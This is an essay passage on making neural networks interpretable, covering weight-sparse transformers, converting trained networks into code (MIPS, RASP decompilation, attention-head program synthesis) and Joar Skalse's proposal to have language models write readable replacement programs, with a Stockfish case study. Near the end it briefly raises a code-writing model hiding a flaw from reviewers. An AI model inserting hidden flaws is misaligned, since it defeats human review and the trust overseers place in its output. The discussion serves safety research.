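Later work has extended the method without removing its main limit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), models with about 416 million parameters that suggest steps in formal proofs kept high accuracy with 75% of their weights at zero, though that is mild sparsity. *Sparse Transformer*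 (2026) limits how many neurons are active at once instead of how many connections exist, and reports that a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it remains hard to keep weight-sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Turning a trained network into code

Another approach lets a network learn the task in the ordinary way and then extracts a program from it. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a hidden state. Their system, MIPS, works as follows:

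1. It trains the smallest network it can find that gets the task completely right.
2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form, for example by rounding those that are almost whole numbers.
3. It groups the hidden states into clusters and matches each cluster with a set of bits or whole numbers.
4. It searches for short formulas that connect the inputs, hidden states and outputs, and puts them into a Python template.

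When the task was to add two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which stood for the four combinations of an output bit and a carry bit. With clearer names, the core of the resulting program is:

```python
carry = 0
for c, d in zip(s, t):
    output.append(carry ^ c ^ d)
    carry = int(carry + c + d > 1)
```

The program adds numbers by the method children learn at school, but in base two. Michaud and colleagues then used the verifier Dafny to prove that it adds any two binary numbers correctly, which no amount of testing could have shown for the network.

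Code can still be hard to read. For the task of adding the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without its simplifying step produced a program full of constants, such as 198 and 483, that mean nothing to a reader. With that step, it produced an equivalent program that stores five numbers and adds them.

MIPS converted neural networks into working programs on 32 of 62 tasks. These conversions lost no accuracy, because a program counted only if it was always right. The benchmark included only tasks that the networks had already mastered, so the 30 failures all came from the conversion. In some cases the hidden states were too noisy to sort into exact values, and in others the network used a continuous quantity where MIPS required whole numbers.

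When asked to write the programs directly, GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 tasks, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo missed. The comparison is rather unfair to GPT-4 Turbo, which had three attempts and saw one pair of lists in each. MIPS trained its networks for at least 10,000 steps on batches of 4,096 examples, so it isn't a few-shot method.

Transformers are harder to convert because information can take many paths through the layers. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite a small transformer as a program in a variant of RASP, a language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They then delete everything that makes little difference to the output. One four-layer model, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, became a program of 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced it to three lines,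 which count the characters and pick the most common one.

Huang and colleagues' method found short programs only when a model had learned its task well enough to handle inputs longer than those it was trained on. They trained models on inputs shorter than 50 symbols and tested them on lengths up to 150. The method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks whose models handled the longer inputs and failed on the three whose models didn't. On a set of simple formal languages, it succeeded for 9 of the 14 whose models handled longer inputs and for none of the other three.

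Here, the models that generalised best were also the easiest to turn into code, so readability and capability rose together. A model that has learned a real rule can be written as a shorter program than one that relies on many special cases. A conversion counted as successful if the program matched the model on at least 90% of inputs, so the programs aren't perfect copies. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of it might.

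Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried some of those parts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of which tokens an attention head attends to and asked for a Python function that reproduces the pattern from the text alone. Covering all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150. To score a program, they compared its attention weights $\hat{A}$ with the real weights $A$:

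$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

If an attention head splits its weight 0.7 to 0.3 between two tokens and the program puts all the weight on the first, the score is 0.7/1.3, or about 54%. The best programs averaged 69% for GPT-2 and 79% for Llama-3B.

Hayes and colleagues then replaced attention heads in the models with the programs, starting with the closest matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Scores on question-answering tests barely changed until they had replaced 30% to 40% of the heads.

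Many of the replaced attention heads were doing very little, so this result does not show that a third of a language model could be ordinary code. Deleting the same heads gave almost the same test scores as replacing them with programs, up to about half the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Many of the heads that were easy to replace attend mainly to the first token, regardless of the text. The programs did beat deletion once the replacements included heads that mattered. However, the programs reproduce only which tokens a head attends to, while the model's weights still determine what the head copies from those tokens.

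### Asking for a readable replacement

These methods all start from a network's own way of doing a task, which may be needlessly complicated. In *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse proposes having a language model write a new program for the task, which could work completely differently from the network. People could check the program without understanding the model that wrote it, just as they can check a mathematical proof without trusting the mathematician. If the program gave medical advice, for example, they could perhaps establish that no input makes it recommend homeopathy.

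It isn't obvious that a readable program exists for a job such as running a company. Skalse's answer is that if it doesn't, efforts to interpret networks are in trouble too:

1. Suppose people could fully interpret a network that runs a company.
2. They could then write down what it does in steps that people can follow, and those steps would be a readable program for running a company.
3. So if no such program exists, nobody can fully interpret the network.

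The argument works if "fully" means an account of everything that makes the network good at its job, but it doesn't apply to more modest aims. For example, researchers might be able to tell that a network is lying without being able to write down how it does anything else.

A comment on Skalse's essay gives a version that allows for partial success. It compares two problems: explaining a given network, and producing any system that does the job about as well, along with an explanation of that system. Anyone who solves the first has also solved the second, because the network and its explanation would qualify. So the second is no harder, and it may be much easier, since the designer can choose a structure that is simple to explain.

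### Stockfish and the size of the code

Other AI safety researchers have worked out a similar plan in more detail. Language models would build a system in plain code and improve it through small changes. People and other models would review and test each change. Very small neural networks could handle steps that nobody can write as code.

Their best precedent is the chess program Stockfish, which was far stronger than any human before it used a neural network. Between versions 1.0 and 10, its rating rose from 2748 to 3528, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. By the standard rating formula, a player with a lead of 780 points scores

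$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-780/400}} \approx 0.99$$

per game. A program can evidently improve enormously without growing, provided that automatic tests can tell which changes help.

Chess is an unusually favourable case because its rules are exact and a computer can play thousands of test games overnight. Code length also doesn't reflect a program's numerical settings, which developers can improve without adding a line and may find hard to justify except by the games the program wins. In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, which made the program even stronger.

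The researchers roughly estimate that broader abilities would take 100 million lines of code, about the size of Apple's macOS. They assume ten lines per concept and about 10 million concepts, the number someone would know after learning one every minute for 20 years. The estimate shows that the total need not be absurdly large, but ten lines is doubtful for a concept such as "mug", which nobody has managed to capture in a program of any length. Reviewing the result at two minutes per concept would also take one person 38 years without sleep.

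No one had written a strong Go program or a good general image classifier in plain code before deep learning. The researchers reply that people are slow programmers, and that language models may do better. They also cite work that extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing network, and taught them to grandmasters. This shows that people can learn some of what a network has learned, though grandmasters fill in a great deal that a program would have to spell out.

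One test of the approach used photographs of a daisy-like flower. The system combined the results of separate small networks for parts such as petals and the central disc, instead of using one network for the whole flower. It distinguished these flowers from other images 76% of the time (79% in an earlier version of the results), compared with 92% for an ordinary three-layer network with about 1,000 parameters. Half the images showed the flower, so guessing would score 50%.

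That is three times as many errors, even though the system still used networks to recognise the parts. More work might well narrow the gap, since this was a quick prototype for one kind of flower, and the researchers had to sort the image segments by hand after language models proved unreliable at it. But there is no general reason to expect dividing a task to improve accuracy. In *One Network Fits All?*, Agarwala, Das and colleagues (2021) proved that a single simple network can learn many unrelated tasks at once, although some ways of combining them require much more data. Readability is therefore the main argument for dividing a system into modules.

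### Edge cases, hunches and programs nobody can find

Rules for hard tasks tend to need many exceptions. One reply to Skalse gives the example of judging whether a piece of text is positive or negative. A rule that counts "love" as positive needs an exception for "I wanted to love this film", which needs another for "I wanted to love this film, and I did". The commenter expects such a set of rules to fail more often than a small network trained on the task.

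Skalse replies that the main problem with old rule-based systems was the labour. IBM's Watson, which answered quiz questions, took a large team four years, but a fleet of language models could do the equivalent of 1,000 years of work over a weekend. Even with that labour available, rules could still interfere with one another, as the ones for commas and "Sr." did in the names program, and 1,000 years of work would produce many more rules that could do so.

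Some knowledge also has no explanation beyond the fact that it works. A strong chess program may give weight to an odd-looking feature of a position only because positions with that feature tend to lead to wins. Skalse doesn't consider this a problem as long as the rule is clear. "When solving a maze, start from the end" is useful advice that anyone can follow, even if nobody can say why it helps. That seems right for a few hundred such rules, but a million of them, each with its own numerical weight, would effectively be a neural network.

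The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a readable program may exist but be too hard to find. Every example of general intelligence so far, whether a brain or a network, is a huge system shaped by learning, and writing one as code may be much harder than training one. Skalse grants that finding the program could be infeasible even with powerful AI. A model that could write it might also be able to hide a flaw that reviewers would miss. Skalse accepts that the model must at least write the code honestly, but thinks this is easier to arrange than making an independent agent safe, because writing a program is a limited task.

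Both sides of this exchange end up favouring mixed systems. A chess program can use ordinary code to search ahead and a network only to evaluate the resulting positions. People can read the search code. The network only outputs a score, so it can't make an illegal move. Language models could also write a thousand Python functions that detect familiar features, such as whether a player still has both bishops or has pawns in front of the king. The network would take the functions' outputs as inputs and might need far fewer weights.

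We don't know how much smaller the network could be, but chess would be a good place to find out. Researchers could add the functions, shrink the network until the program starts losing more games, and see how much of the program they still can't read.
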